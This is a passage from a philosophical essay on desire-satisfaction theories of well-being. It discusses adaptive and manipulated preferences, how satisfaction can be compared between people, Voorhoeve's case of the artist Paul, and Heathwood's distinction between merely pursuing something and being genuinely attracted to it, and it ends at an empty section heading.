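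People use the term "adaptive preference" to make two different criticisms. They may mean that a preference is irrational or not really the person's own, or only that it is a poor guide to what others owe that person. For example, a wheelchair user who no longer thinks about taking the train may be rational, but the station should still have a ramp.

### Wants that other people create

Being shut out of school can change what a girl wants without anyone intending it, but an advertiser or a cult leader can choose which wants to create. A preference is manipulated when someone else produces it by bypassing the person's judgement. Not all persuasion is manipulative. A friend who explains why she loves an opera may change what you want by giving you reasons to listen to it.

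Rosati argues that something may not suit a person even if she is capable of caring about it. She objects that religious indoctrination, like hypnosis and brain surgery, changes a person to fit the things she comes to care about. An indoctrinated woman is capable of caring about her new concerns, since she now does, but they may be as alien to her as things she could never care about.

The ratio gives strange results when other people shape preferences. Suppose an advertising campaign makes a thousand people want an expensive watch that only a hundred of them can afford. The ratio goes up for the hundred who buy it, unless they already had everything they wanted, and down for the other nine hundred, unless they had nothing they wanted. If a cult instead taught all thousand to want only to obey, and then let them, they would all have a perfect ratio, so by this measure thorough indoctrination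 is better for people than an ordinary advertising campaign.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the desire theory using an example in which late-night infomercials have left him wanting nothing more than a Flowbee Vacuum Haircut System. His version of the theory requires concurrence: a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it while getting its object. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared some objects of desire to Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust and ashes when eaten. Heathwood thinks the things advertising makes people want are typically like this. If his desire vanishes when the gadget arrives, the theory doesn't imply that getting it was good for him.

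Heathwood may instead like the gadget but have overspent to buy it. The purchase is good in itself but bad for him all things considered, because it frustrates other desires he will have later. If he likes the gadget and can afford it, he accepts that he is better off, and he thinks we shouldn't deny this merely because we object to how the desire arose.

That seems right for a haircutting gadget. It is less convincing for a cult, where the desire lasts and the members are glad to have what they want. Critics might say that such desires aren't authentic, or conflict with the person's true self. Heathwood answers that he can only take this to mean that a desire conflicts with many of the person's other desires, in which case satisfying it may be bad for her all things considered. But the more completely a cult reshapes someone, the fewer conflicting desires she has left. On Heathwood's account,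 successful indoctrination would therefore make an implanted desire authentic, when the critics mean to call it inauthentic.

His argument also leaves out the comparison with a life in which the desire never arose. He decides whether satisfying a desire is good in itself by comparing two lives that differ only in whether the desire is satisfied. This shows that someone who already wants the gadget is better off with it than without it, but not that she is better off than if she had never seen the advertisement. Heathwood's simple theory adds up satisfied desires, so it implies that seeing the advertisement made her better off, if she goes on enjoying the gadget and gives up nothing for it. This is plausible enough for a useful gadget, but it is much harder to accept that a cult benefits its members by giving them the desire to obey.

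### Discounting desires by their origin

A theorist could refuse to count desires with bad origins, such as hypnosis, indoctrination or deprivation. This would keep the cult from raising anyone's well-being by implanting wants. But as Dietz objects, the hypnotised woman still seems better off with her book. His point is stronger for aversions. If a cruel experimenter gives a child a terror of dogs, and the child must then live in a house full of them, living there is surely bad for the child. A theory that discounted the aversion because of its origin would imply that living with the dogs does the child no harm in itself.

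Dietz's second objection is that properly formed desires can still multiply. If well-being is the total satisfaction of such desires, people would be better off forming more of them, as long as the new ones were going to be satisfied. Someone who reflected calmly and came to want many things that were already the case would gain from each new desire, as Gertrude does under totalism.

The proposal also misses desires that deprivation has removed, because it tests only the origins of desires a person still has. This matters especially for the ratio. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires and satisfies six of them. Deprivation then makes her stop wanting three of the four things she lacks, and her ratio rises from 0.6 to 6/7, or about 0.86. None of her seven remaining desires has a bad history, so the proposal discounts nothing and the ratio stays at 0.86.

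To get back to 0.6, the theorist would have to count the three desires the woman would still have if her options had stayed open. Tully's objection about his abandoned wish to be an astronaut then applies. The theorist could reply that deprivation took her desires away, whereas Tully outgrew his. But Clara and Ines lost the same ambition after the same rejection, and counting it against both would penalise Ines for having come to terms with it. Counting it only against Clara would imply that she is worse off than Ines because she didn't notice how she changed, even if they have the same career and enjoy it equally.

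The origins of a preference matter much more to someone who treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. If Jayamma says she is content with her job but has never had the chance to do another, her contentment is weak evidence about whether skilled work would suit her better. This is true whether or not her contentment is irrational, and even if she is better off keeping her job than losing it.

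## Comparing satisfaction when the preferences themselves differ

To decide whether the girl who left school at twelve would have been better off as an engineer, we have to compare two lives in which she wants different things. Comparisons between people raise the same problem, because no two people want exactly the same things. The satisfaction ratio puts everyone on a common scale, but calculating it requires a list of each person's desires. Economists who start from preferences over whole outcomes have no such list, so they need a different ratio that measures how high an outcome stands in a person's own ranking.

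### Scores between the worst and the best option

A range-normalised score places a person between the worst option in her ranking, at 0, and the best, at 1. If u(x) is a number representing how highly she ranks option x, then:

Score of x = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

The numbers come from a person's preferences over lotteries. Suppose a woman lives in a house near the sea. The best option she knows of is a house on the beach, and the worst is a flat beside a motorway. We offer to swap her house for a lottery ticket that gives her the beach house with probability p and the flat otherwise. She would accept if p were nearly 1 and refuse if it were nearly 0, so she is indifferent at some value in between. That value, say 0.8, is her score. On the standard theory of choice under risk, the value of a lottery is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Her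 indifference therefore means that u(house) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst), and solving for p gives the formula above.

The score does not depend on the zero or unit a theorist picks for u. Similarly, 20°C and 68°F are both one fifth of the way from water's freezing point to its boiling point.

But her score can change when the best or worst option on the scale changes. Suppose the flat is at 0, the beach house at 100 and her own house at 80. She then reads about people who live on private islands, and she would like that enough to put it at 160. Her score falls from 0.8 to 80/160, or 0.5, although nothing in her life has changed. The lottery gives the same answer, since she would now swap her house for an even chance of the island or the flat. A new worst option raises her score. If she had instead read about a prison where life would be at −80, her score would have risen to 160/180,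 or about 0.89.

The woman only has to rank the island above the beach house. She doesn't have to long for it the way the gardener longed for the sailing boat.

Reading about the island lowers her score and also the amount that an improvement adds to it. A move from 60 to 80 used to add 0.2 and now adds 0.125. A government that gave priority to the lowest scores would therefore do more for her than before, while one that maximised the sum of everyone's scores would do less. Neither change seems a sensible response to her reading.

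A theorist could try to fix the ends of the scale. Using only the options open to a person fails, because a prisoner who can choose between two meals and gets the one he prefers would score 1. Using every possible option, ranked as the person would rank it if fully informed, would keep the score steady, since the informed version of the woman already knows about islands. But this requires a best possible life, and perhaps for every life there is a slightly better one. If the best possible life is far better than any life people have, most real lives may also fall within a small part of the scale.

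### Hausman's case against the theory

In 1995 Hausman argued that anyone who equates well-being with preference satisfaction is committed to scores of this kind, and that this is a reason to reject the theory. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a machine-written summary of his article that Hausman reportedly considers accurate, sets out the steps of the argument.

Suppose first that we know only the order in which two people, Ira and Jill, rank their options. We can tell whether each of them is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between, but we can't compare two positions in between. Counting the options above and below each person's position doesn't help, because there is no single correct way to divide the possibilities into options, and there are infinitely many options once we include lotteries. The count would also depend on what Ira and Jill can imagine,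 which has no moral importance.

Preferences among lotteries add information about the distances between options, but Hausman thinks this helps only if each ranking has a top and a bottom, because otherwise the distance above and below every option is infinite for both people. When the rankings do have a top and a bottom, he thinks the only correct way to compare them is the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1. Other writers had defended this rule as a way to treat people fairly. Hausman instead argues that someone at the bottom of her ranking has none of her preferences satisfied, so her preferences can't be more or less satisfied than those of anyone else at the bottom.

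He also imagines that Jill's preferences change to match Ira's while her welfare stays the same. If the tops of their two rankings stood for different levels of welfare, her welfare would have to change when her ranking became the same as his, which contradicts the assumption that it stays the same.

Hausman accepts that on the zero-one rule, people good at imagining bliss come out worse off and people good at imagining misery better off. He blames this on the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, not the rule. Morality requires us to compare how well off people are, and two people at the same point in their rankings often don't seem equally well off. He also rejects the fallback view that satisfied preferences are only a sign of well-being, because he thinks satisfaction is too hard to measure to be a good sign. This fits awkwardly with the evidential account that he and McPherson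 later defended.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that requiring a theory of well-being to allow ethically acceptable comparisons could also undermine other plausible theories of the good.

The claim about the bottom of the ranking looks doubtful. Suppose the worst life Jill can imagine is one of constant torture, while Ira has led such a sheltered life that he can imagine nothing worse than a dull job. If each gets the worst life they can imagine, the zero-one rule implies that they are equally badly off. Hausman would agree that this is absurd and conclude that well-being isn't preference satisfaction. But someone who thinks that wants have strengths can deny that Jill's and Ira's preferences are equally satisfied, because Jill gets something she is desperate to avoid and Ira gets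 something he mildly dislikes. The same reply applies to Jill's change of preferences, since her welfare may well change if she comes to care less about what she has.

### Comparing strengths of desire

Barrett proposes roughly this solution. He would compare people's desires instead of their preferences, because he thinks no existing proposal explains how to compare preference satisfaction objectively. Pruss (2025) illustrates the difference with two people who can each eat either a brownie or ice cream, and who both prefer the brownie. Their preferences give us nothing more to compare.

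Their desires may still differ a great deal. Suppose one of them wants the brownie with strength 9 and the ice cream with strength 8, and the other wants them with strengths 9 and 1. One of them has to take the ice cream. On range-normalised scores it doesn't matter who, because each would drop from 1 to 0. Measured by strength of desire, the first person would lose 1 unit and the second 8, so the first should take it.

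Pruss adds that preferences have no natural zero. Adding a constant to all the numbers that represent a person's preferences leaves the preferences unchanged, but it can change which outcomes count as positive. This matters to a utilitarian who thinks it is good to create people whose desire satisfaction is positive and bad to create people whose satisfaction is negative. The zero of a range-normalised score can't separate the two groups, because it marks only the worst option a person has ranked, which might be a pleasant life.

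Comparing strengths works only if a unit of desire is the same size in different people, which the example assumes. Barrett thinks we can make a limited range of these comparisons objectively, is optimistic about extending the range, and calls for more research. Some cases seem clear. A starving man wants bread more than a well-fed man wants a second dessert, and anyone who denied this would have to explain away how differently the two feel and behave. It is much less clear whether one person's wish for a quiet life is stronger than another's wish for fame.

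*Affect, Desire and Interpretation* (Williams 2023) offers one account of what could make the strengths of different people's desires comparable. Williams holds that what a person desires depends on which interpretation of that person is correct. He includes how good or bad experiences feel among the facts that help settle the correct interpretation, and uses these feelings to connect one person's desires with another's. This account suits the case of the starving man, but many desires involve little feeling, such as the desire that one's will be carried out. A hedonist may also ask why we shouldn't measure well-being by the feelings themselves if they are what make desires comparable.

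### Preferences about which preferences to have

Another way to compare people still uses preferences but widens what they are about. Greaves and Lederman trace it to Harsanyi's 1953 work. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Nothing in their two rankings connects a place in one with a place in the other. But Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. This is an extended preference, a preference over combinations of a situation and a set of preferences to have in it. A ranking of such combinations includes comparisons between people.

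The difficulty is deciding whose extended preferences to use. Hausman objects that whether Ira is better off than Jill shouldn't depend on which of them a bystander would prefer to be. A bystander might prefer to be Jill because she is noble, which needn't make her better off. If the bystander prefers to be Ira because he thinks Ira is better off, his belief explains his preference, so the preference can't be what makes the belief true.

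Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of combining everyone's extended preferences into one common ranking has a serious drawback. If people can rank other people's lives however they like, the common ranking might imply that Laurence is better off eating meat even though he prefers fish, which conflicts with the theory's aim of respecting what people want for themselves. A theorist could add that one life is at least as good as another only if every rational and fully informed person ranks it at least as high. But Olga and Neil disagree about whether an academic's life is better than a banker's. If both are rational, neither life is better, and the two aren't equally good either. Since somebody disagrees about almost any pair of lives, almost no lives would be comparable. If even one rational person thought education a curse, we couldn't say that a life with more education was better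 than an otherwise identical life with less.

The remaining option is to insist that fully rational people would all agree. Greaves and Lederman think this makes the theory circular, because a life is then better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

### Paul the artist

These objections concern disagreement between people, but a person can also disagree with his later self. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that this causes trouble even if we use only that person's extended preferences. Voorhoeve wants a public standard of welfare that a society could use to settle questions of justice. As far as is reasonable, it should count the things each person wants and weight them as she does, and it should not treat any one view of the good life as superior. The philosopher Richard Arneson had proposed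 measuring how well people satisfy the preferences they would have about their own lives if they were fully informed and rational. He called the good on this view an "empty basket" that each person fills.

Voorhoeve separates two kinds of preference. A person's limited preferences rank situations on the assumption that her preferences stay the same. Her extended preferences rank situations together with the preferences she would have in them. Two gourmands may enjoy the same dishes equally, and so have the same limited preferences about food, but differ in their extended preferences because only one of them would rather lose his taste for fine dining and acquire a taste for music. Two hedonists may have the same extended preferences because they agree that the best life is the most pleasant one, whatever produces the pleasure, but differ in their limited preferences because one enjoys only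 music and the other only food.

Voorhoeve argues that a measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because people care about what they want as well as about getting it. Someone committed to ending world poverty also wants to go on caring about it. A good friend takes steps to keep her side of the friendship alive. A person who would adopt whichever aims were easiest to satisfy would have no such commitments, and he thinks she would lack a central part of most people's lives.

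Suppose Paul is a struggling artist with an artist's preferences. The best life he can think of is being a successful artist with those same preferences, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. We score these lives 1 and 0 and use the lottery method to score others. Paul is indifferent between his present life and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best life and a 0.2 chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8.

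He could also go to business school, which would give him a banker's preferences and then a successful career in banking. He thinks a life devoted to art is superior to any other, so he scores this future at 0.3. But if he went, he would come to think that banking was the best possible life and score it at 1. Voorhoeve stipulates that the change would not come from oppression or manipulation, and that he would see nothing wrong with how it happened, either as an artist or as a banker.

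| Life | Score by the artist's preferences | Score by the banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's preferences | 0.8 | not given |
| Successful banker with a banker's preferences | 0.3 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, art scores 0.8 and banking scores 1, so business school would improve his welfare. This standard always agrees with Paul's view of his life at the time. But it gives no weight to his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. Money that helped him keep painting would count for less than money that turned him into a banker, only because a banker's preferences are easier to satisfy.

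If we judge both lives by his present preferences instead, the artist's life scores 0.8 and the banker's 0.3. This takes into account his interest in what he becomes, but suppose he becomes a banker anyway, and ten years later someone offers to turn him back into an artist. Accepting would make him better off by his original preferences but worse off by the preferences he has as a banker, so to say that he should accept is to judge him by values he no longer holds.

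Voorhoeve also considers a weighted average, with each set of preferences counting in proportion to the time Paul has it. If he had an artist's preferences for thirty years and has now had a banker's for ten, the artist's preferences get a weight of 0.75. Banking scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.475. Going back to being a struggling artist scores at least 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, even if the banker gives that life a score of 0. So the average still implies that he would be better off changing back, and will do so until he has been a banker for at least fifteen years. The average also implies, in Voorhoeve's example, that evening classes in art appreciation would improve the banker's welfare although he sees no value in them.

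The average can also override the preferences Paul has as an artist. If he goes to business school after ten years as an artist and is then a banker for thirty, his preferences as a banker get three quarters of the weight. His life as a banker scores 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, which is higher than the 0.8 he would get by remaining an artist, so his wish not to become a banker is overridden. An average therefore has both faults, each in a weaker form.

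Part of this argument depends on a weakness of range-normalised scores. When we judge each life by the preferences Paul has in it, we compare 0.8 on the artist's scale with 1 on the banker's, and nothing guarantees that the two scales match. Suppose that Paul the banker learns of an even grander career, which he rates at 160 and his own at 100. His score falls to 0.625, below the artist's 0.8, although he is no less successful than before. But Voorhoeve's main point still holds, because it depends only on how Paul ranks the two lives, and no choice of scale changes the fact that he prefers art as an artist and banking as a banker.

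A preference theorist could reply that Paul would be better off as a banker but may still reasonably refuse, as Heathwood said of the billionaire's offer. This explains why we shouldn't push Paul into business school. It helps less when preference satisfaction is used as a public standard, because a government using that standard to decide how to spend money would still count making Paul a banker as an improvement.

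### Brandt and Hare on changing desires

Richard Brandt, as Heathwood quotes him, regarded change over time as the "fundamental difficulty" for the desire theory. A person may now want something that he didn't want before and that he will later wish had never happened. Voorhoeve thinks Brandt's version of the problem is too broad, because some changes in preference don't create this difficulty. Suppose a hedonist plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. She still wants whichever dinner would be more pleasant, so we can judge both dinners by that standard. The difficulty arises only when her extended preferences, such as this one for the more pleasant dinner, change.

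Few people are such consistent hedonists, but Heathwood gives an example that doesn't assume hedonism. For years, a man wants to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but as the day approaches he becomes strongly averse to it. It seems best for him not to jump, however long he wanted to. This suggests that we should ignore past desires. R.M. Hare drew a more general conclusion and counted only what he called now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, meaning preferences about what happens at the time the person has them. The man's old desire to jump at forty was a now-for-then preference, so Hare wouldn't count it.

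Hare's restriction gives a clear answer about Paul, but the answer won't satisfy him as an artist. Paul's wish not to turn into a banker is about his future, so the restriction excludes it. That leaves only how well each life suits him while he is living it, which is very close to judging each life by the preferences he has in it. Like that method, the restriction ignores Paul's interest in what he becomes. The restriction is plausible for skydiving because most people don't mind losing interest in it, but Paul minds very much about losing his interest in art.

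Heathwood notes that the restriction may also exclude too much by ruling out desires about the past. If the man would regret for years that he hadn't jumped, perhaps it was in his interest to force himself. Accepting this would mean counting desires about the past while ignoring desires about the future. Heathwood suggests this difference could be justified because people can be aware that a desire about the present or past is satisfied, but can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. For Paul, this asymmetry makes matters worse, because the banker's gladness that he went to business school would count, but the artist's dread of going would not.

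A narrower rule would ignore a past desire only if the person wanted it satisfied on condition that he still had it. The desire to skydive is probably conditional in this way, while people's wishes about their own funerals are not. The artist's devotion to art isn't conditional either, so his old preferences would still count under this rule. But the rule gives them too much weight, because they would count against the banker for the rest of his life.

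### A public list of goods

Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a standard that doesn't measure preference satisfaction. He suggests a public list of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important parts of a good life. It would include broad goods, such as developing one's capacities, living as one wants with family and friends, job satisfaction, and success in one's main endeavours, as well as more specific ones, such as health, leisure and wealth. It should also include whatever generally helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have.

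The usual objection to a single list with the same weights for everyone is that it doesn't respect each person's own view of what is good for her. Voorhoeve answers that the objection assumes preference satisfaction would do better. Since no preference measure can fully respect people whose extended preferences change, he suggests that a list may be the best we can do.

The list has advantages. The woman near the sea has the same house, health and friends after reading about the island, so she does as well by the list as before. The resources that help Paul keep caring about art count in his favour, which they don't if we judge him by the preferences he ends up with. The list also doesn't judge the banker by an artist's values, because he too can use most of what is on it.

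But Voorhoeve shows only that every preference measure sometimes fails to respect people's views, not that a list fails less often. He says that judging people by the preferences they have at the time always respects their choices between options that leave their preferences unchanged. Judging them by a list can override even those choices. Suppose a monk has wanted to live in poverty since he was young and never changes his mind. His poverty is good for him by any of the preference measures, but a loss by a list that includes wealth. So using a list respects people less in the ordinary case, where their preferences don't change, and it can make up for this only if deep changes like Paul's are common or matter a great deal.

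Voorhoeve's own requirement also creates a problem for the weights. The standard should reflect, as far as is reasonable, the relative importance each person gives to things, and a list with the same weights for everyone can't do this when people disagree. For example, Rob, a banker who has always had a banker's preferences, could accept every item on the list, as Paul does, and still disagree with him about which of them is better off, because Rob thinks wealth matters a great deal and Paul thinks it hardly matters.

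## When a satisfied preference does its holder little good

Rob and Paul disagree about which of them is better off because they value different things. But one person can seem to live better than another even when both want the same things, equally strongly, and get the same share of them. Suppose Mara and Jo have the same ten equally strong desires and have satisfied the same nine, including one for a garden. Mara spends every evening in hers. Jo would refuse to sell hers, but she gets nothing from it and seldom goes out there. Each woman has a ratio of 0.9, and the other three rules don't distinguish between them either.

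All four formulas treat the women alike because S(x) records only how far the thing a person wants has come about. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) contrasts two accounts of what is good for someone whose desire is satisfied. If Ronnie wants to dance and does, the good might be the dancing, or it might be the combination of the dancing and his wanting to dance. Van Weelden prefers the simpler answer because the dancing is what appeals to Ronnie. The two accounts explain differently why the evening was good for him, but both can give him the same level of well-being, so neither would distinguish Mara from Jo. To do that, a theorist has to change which desires count or how much they count.

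### The allergenic pie

Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would fully satisfy his desire but would clearly be against his interests.

Most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake, which excludes some desires that rest on mistakes. A woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there gains nothing from the snow if she has to cancel her trip. But the restriction doesn't exclude Heathwood's desire for the pie, because he wants it for its own sake. He also suspects that the restriction excludes too much. A father may long to see top marks on his son's report card only because of what they lead to, yet seeing them seems good for him.

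The standard response is to count idealised preferences, which here means what Heathwood would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. Those facts can't include what is good for him, because the theory is supposed to explain that. He probably wouldn't want the pie if he knew what it would do to him, but this is a guess about his psychology. If he would want it anyway, the idealised theory still implies that eating it is good for him.

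James Griffin's caviar example raises a more serious problem for the informed theory. Griffin doesn't like caviar, but he might want it if he fully appreciated what it can taste like to a trained palate. Giving him caviar now, without the training, would do him no good. The theory implies that it would, because he would want it if he were better informed. Heathwood points out that this seems to abandon the idea that made the desire theory attractive, which is that what is good for people must engage them as they are.

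Idealising also makes the satisfaction ratio depend on things the person has never heard of. Suppose that with full information, the woman with twelve equally strong desires, six of them satisfied, would lose two of the frustrated ones but form ten new ones, all unsatisfied, for pleasures and places she doesn't know about. Her ratio would fall from 6/12 (0.5) to 6/20 (0.3), although she misses none of these things.

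Many idealisers therefore appeal to an ideal advisor. On this view, what is good for a person is what her fully informed self would want for her as she actually is. Griffin's informed self may love caviar and still not want the untrained Griffin to have any. But an informed self might despise his ignorant actual self and wish him ill. Richard Arneson describes an advisor whose only aim is to promote the person's well-being, but Heathwood objects that the account then looks circular, because it defines what is good for someone as whatever an advisor who wanted what was good for that person would choose.

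Both repairs make it hard to infer a person's preferences from their choices. A café's records show that customers wanted the pie, but not what they would have wanted if they had known everything about it, or what a wiser self would have wanted for them. Anyone who estimates those preferences has to rely on their own view of what the customers would learn and how they would respond.

### Good in itself, bad in its effects

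Heathwood argues that cases like the pie don't require changing the preference-satisfaction theory, because eating the pie, like buying a gadget one can't afford, is good in itself and bad only in its effects. In another of his examples, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Over the next few minutes, before any illness begins, he is surely better off if he drinks than if his throat stays parched. Drinking makes his life as a whole go worse because the illness frustrates many of his later desires. Similarly, a dental patient who avoids the drill gets what he wants today but then has toothache for weeks.

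The satisfaction ratio can give the same result. Suppose the man's desire to drink has a strength of 5, and the illness would frustrate desires with a total strength of 20 that he would otherwise satisfy. He satisfies 5 out of 25 if he drinks, a ratio of 0.2, and 20 out of 25 if he doesn't, a ratio of 0.8.

But Heathwood's own theory adds up satisfactions and frustrations over a life. To see why this matters, suppose the river contains a poison that kills painlessly within a minute. The man's desires so far have had a total strength of 1,000, of which he has satisfied 700. If he doesn't drink, his future desires will have the same total strength, and he will satisfy the same share of them.

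| | Satisfied | Frustrated | Net balance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He drinks and dies | 705 | 300 | 405 | 0.701 |
| He stays thirsty and lives | 1,400 | 605 | 795 | 0.698 |

Drinking is a disaster for him when measured by net balance but a slight improvement when measured by the lifetime ratio, because the ratio ignores the satisfaction he loses by dying. A defender of the ratio could calculate it for each day and add up the results, so that lost years would count as a loss. But they would then need to explain why totals matter across days when only proportions matter within a day.

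Heathwood applies the same distinction to people who want to be badly off. A man who feels guilty about past crimes takes a boring, exhausting job to punish himself. Heathwood says that satisfying his desire to be badly off is good in itself, but the job's daily frustrations must outweigh that good, or he wouldn't be badly off. If the desire is too strong, it creates a puzzle. Suppose his frustrations bring his well-being to −6, and his desire for negative well-being has a strength of 10. That desire is then satisfied, which raises his well-being to 4, so the desire isn't satisfied after all. Heathwood replies that such puzzles also arise for anyone who wants none of their desires to be satisfied, so they aren't specific to theories of well-being.

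The defence works whenever getting one thing deprives a person of other things he wants more. This covers most everyday mistakes without requiring a description of an ideal self. The critic's remaining examples are desires that have no bad effects but still seem to do people little good when satisfied.

### The grass counter

John Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He isn't mistaken about lawns, and it's hard to see why more information would have to change his mind. Heathwood reports a suspicion that people who expect it to change unconsciously assume that an ideal self wouldn't desire worthless things. That assumption requires some things to be worth having whether or not anyone wants them, which the desire theory denies.

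Heathwood replies that the grass counter's life is poor in some way other than well-being. He considers what "pointless" could mean. The counting isn't a bad means to some end, because the man wants it for its own sake. Nor is it wicked, and if it is morally neutral, so is playing the piano or collecting stamps. Perhaps it lacks excellence, but a life can lack excellence without being bad for the person living it, and stopping him from counting would probably harm him. Heathwood also imagines enjoying piped music in a dentist's waiting room while his twin listens to a Mozart concerto on headphones. If they want and enjoy their music equally, it is hard to say why Heathwood is worse off.

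The comparison is persuasive for an hour in a waiting room but less so for a whole life, the case in which Heathwood admits that the examples have most force. Parents who learned that their daughter would happily count blades of grass for sixty years would probably be sorry for her sake. Heathwood can say that they also want her to achieve something, and that this is separate from wanting her to be well off. The critic will answer that achievement is one of the things they want for her own good. This disagreement is about what well-being consists of, so measuring satisfaction more accurately cannot settle it.

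Measuring well-being by the satisfaction ratio requires a stronger claim than Heathwood defends. He argues that counting grass does some good for a man who wants to count it. If counting is all the man wants, his ratio is 1, so by this measure no one could be better off than he is.

Heathwood's position also creates a problem for people who want to use well-being to guide policy. He accepts that a terrorist who wants children to suffer is well off when they do, and he thinks this is part of what makes the situation so unjust. He therefore allows that a benefit to one person may give other people no reason to help bring it about. A government that accepted this would need to decide which satisfactions were worth promoting before it tried to raise them, and it couldn't decide that from the preferences themselves.

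### Desires about distant things

Heathwood thinks one objection defeats the simple theory. In Parfit's example, he wants a stranger to recover, and the stranger does. The recovery seems to have too little to do with Parfit to make his life better, even though it has no bad effects on him and his wish for it wasn't foolish or pointless.

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, holds that satisfying even his most irrelevant desires would be good for him, such as wanting Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue or the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Most people find this absurd, but he accepts it to keep the theory's wide scope, which explains how things people never find out about can harm them. One of his examples, from Joel Feinberg, is Judy, who devotes thirty years to building up an institution. It collapses in disgrace a month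 before she dies, and her friends hide the news from her. Her life plausibly went worse because of this, though nothing changed in her experience.

Even if Lukas is right about well-being, desires like these make his ratio hard to calculate, because someone would have to know how many atoms there are and what colour Napoleon liked. Leaving out the desires we can't check would make the ratio depend on what investigators happen to know.

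One way to exclude such desires is to count only those about the person's own life. Mark Overvold's version counts a desire only if the desired state of affairs requires the person to exist at the time it holds. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but also the team's victory that matters so much to a fan. Heathwood suggests instead requiring the person to be aware that the desire is satisfied. Parfit then gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about, but he would gain if someone told him, which seems right. A fan who watches the team win also benefits.

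If a satisfaction ratio depends on what people believe about their desires, then what they don't know can't hurt them. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires and knows that eight are satisfied and one is frustrated. The tenth is for her husband to be faithful, and she believes he is, but he is having an affair. Counting the facts gives her a ratio of 8/10. If we leave out the tenth desire because she is unaware of its frustration, she has 8/9, and if believing a desire is satisfied is enough, she has 9/10. On either of the last two methods, finding out about the affair makes her worse off but the affair itself does not.

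A theory that counts only subjective satisfaction also comes very close to hedonism. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare*, argues that the most plausible versions of the two theories are equivalent if pleasure can be explained in terms of desire. Heathwood is content with that result, but it is unwelcome to anyone who became a desire theorist because hedonism implied that the deceived wife had lost nothing.

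### Pursuit without attraction

Jo knows she has a garden, so ignorance isn't the problem in her case. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire" that may explain it. In the behavioural sense, wanting something is just being disposed to try to get it, for whatever reason. In the other sense, it means being genuinely attracted to the thing, finding it appealing and viewing it with some enthusiasm. Someone who freely gives up a walk on a fine day to sit with a gloomy acquaintance wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk attracts him. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being.

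He supports this with cases in which people do what they most want, in the behavioural sense, without benefiting:

- Two friends are both dying for the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full and lets the other have it. She craves it all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently. She has plainly given something up for her friend.
- A smoker resists intense cravings for a month because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. At every moment he does what he most wants, but it is a terrible month. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking.
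- Lois, at a museum, hears visitors talking about how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and forms a desire not to be. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than almost any other, but forming it hasn't improved her day.

A measure that infers preferences from choices gets all these cases wrong. It counts the friend's gift as her best outcome, treats the smoker's month as an unbroken success, and credits Lois with a large satisfaction. It also has trouble supplying the weights the formulas need. The order in which a person would choose options provides no weights, and the distances between options inferred from choices between gambles still reflect what the person would pursue, whether or not it attracts them.

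Choices are often a fair guide to well-being because people usually pursue what attracts them, but they are a worse guide when people act from duty, prudence, habit or compulsion. How often choices and reported well-being diverge is an empirical question.

One objection is that Heathwood's restriction excludes too much. A completely unemotional being that aims to win at chess seems better off if it wins. Heathwood replies that such a being wouldn't mind losing at all and would win without any joy or interest, as the chess computer Deep Blue did. He thinks it is then no longer intuitive that winning benefits it. Someone who values achievement for its own sake may disagree, but the desire theory was supposed to do without such values.

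Psychology gives some support to such a distinction. The psychologist Kent Berridge argues that "wanting" can occur without "liking", and that this is especially important for understanding addiction. Heathwood suggests that the desires relevant to well-being are those involved in liking, and that Berridge's wanting is merely behavioural. This would explain why the morning injections in Parfit's drug example don't benefit the addict.

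Attraction and liking don't match exactly, because people can be attracted to things they don't yet have, whereas liking is most naturally a response to something they are experiencing. A smoker may long for a cigarette and then get nothing out of it. Heathwood can reply that being genuinely attracted to something while believing you have it is the same thing as taking pleasure in it. On that view, if the smoker takes no pleasure in the cigarette once he has it, it no longer attracts him, so there is no attraction left to satisfy. But this reply depends on a disputed theory of pleasure, and it makes the measure still harder to apply. Buying cigarettes shows that someone is disposed to get them, and perhaps that they attract him beforehand, but not that he likes smoking them.

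Counting only genuine attractions puts Jo's satisfaction ratio below Mara's, but only slightly. If the garden is the only thing on Jo's list that doesn't attract her, we remove it from both the numerator and the denominator, and her ratio falls from 9/10 to 8/9. Now suppose that only her morning coffee attracts her, and that she still pursues the other things out of habit. She gets her coffee, so her ratio is 1, while Mara, who is enthusiastic about all ten things, stays at 9/10. On totalism, Jo's score falls from 9 to 1. Leaving out desires that do people little good therefore doesn't fix the ratio, because it's easier to satisfy all of someone's desires when fewer are counted.

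### Passing desires

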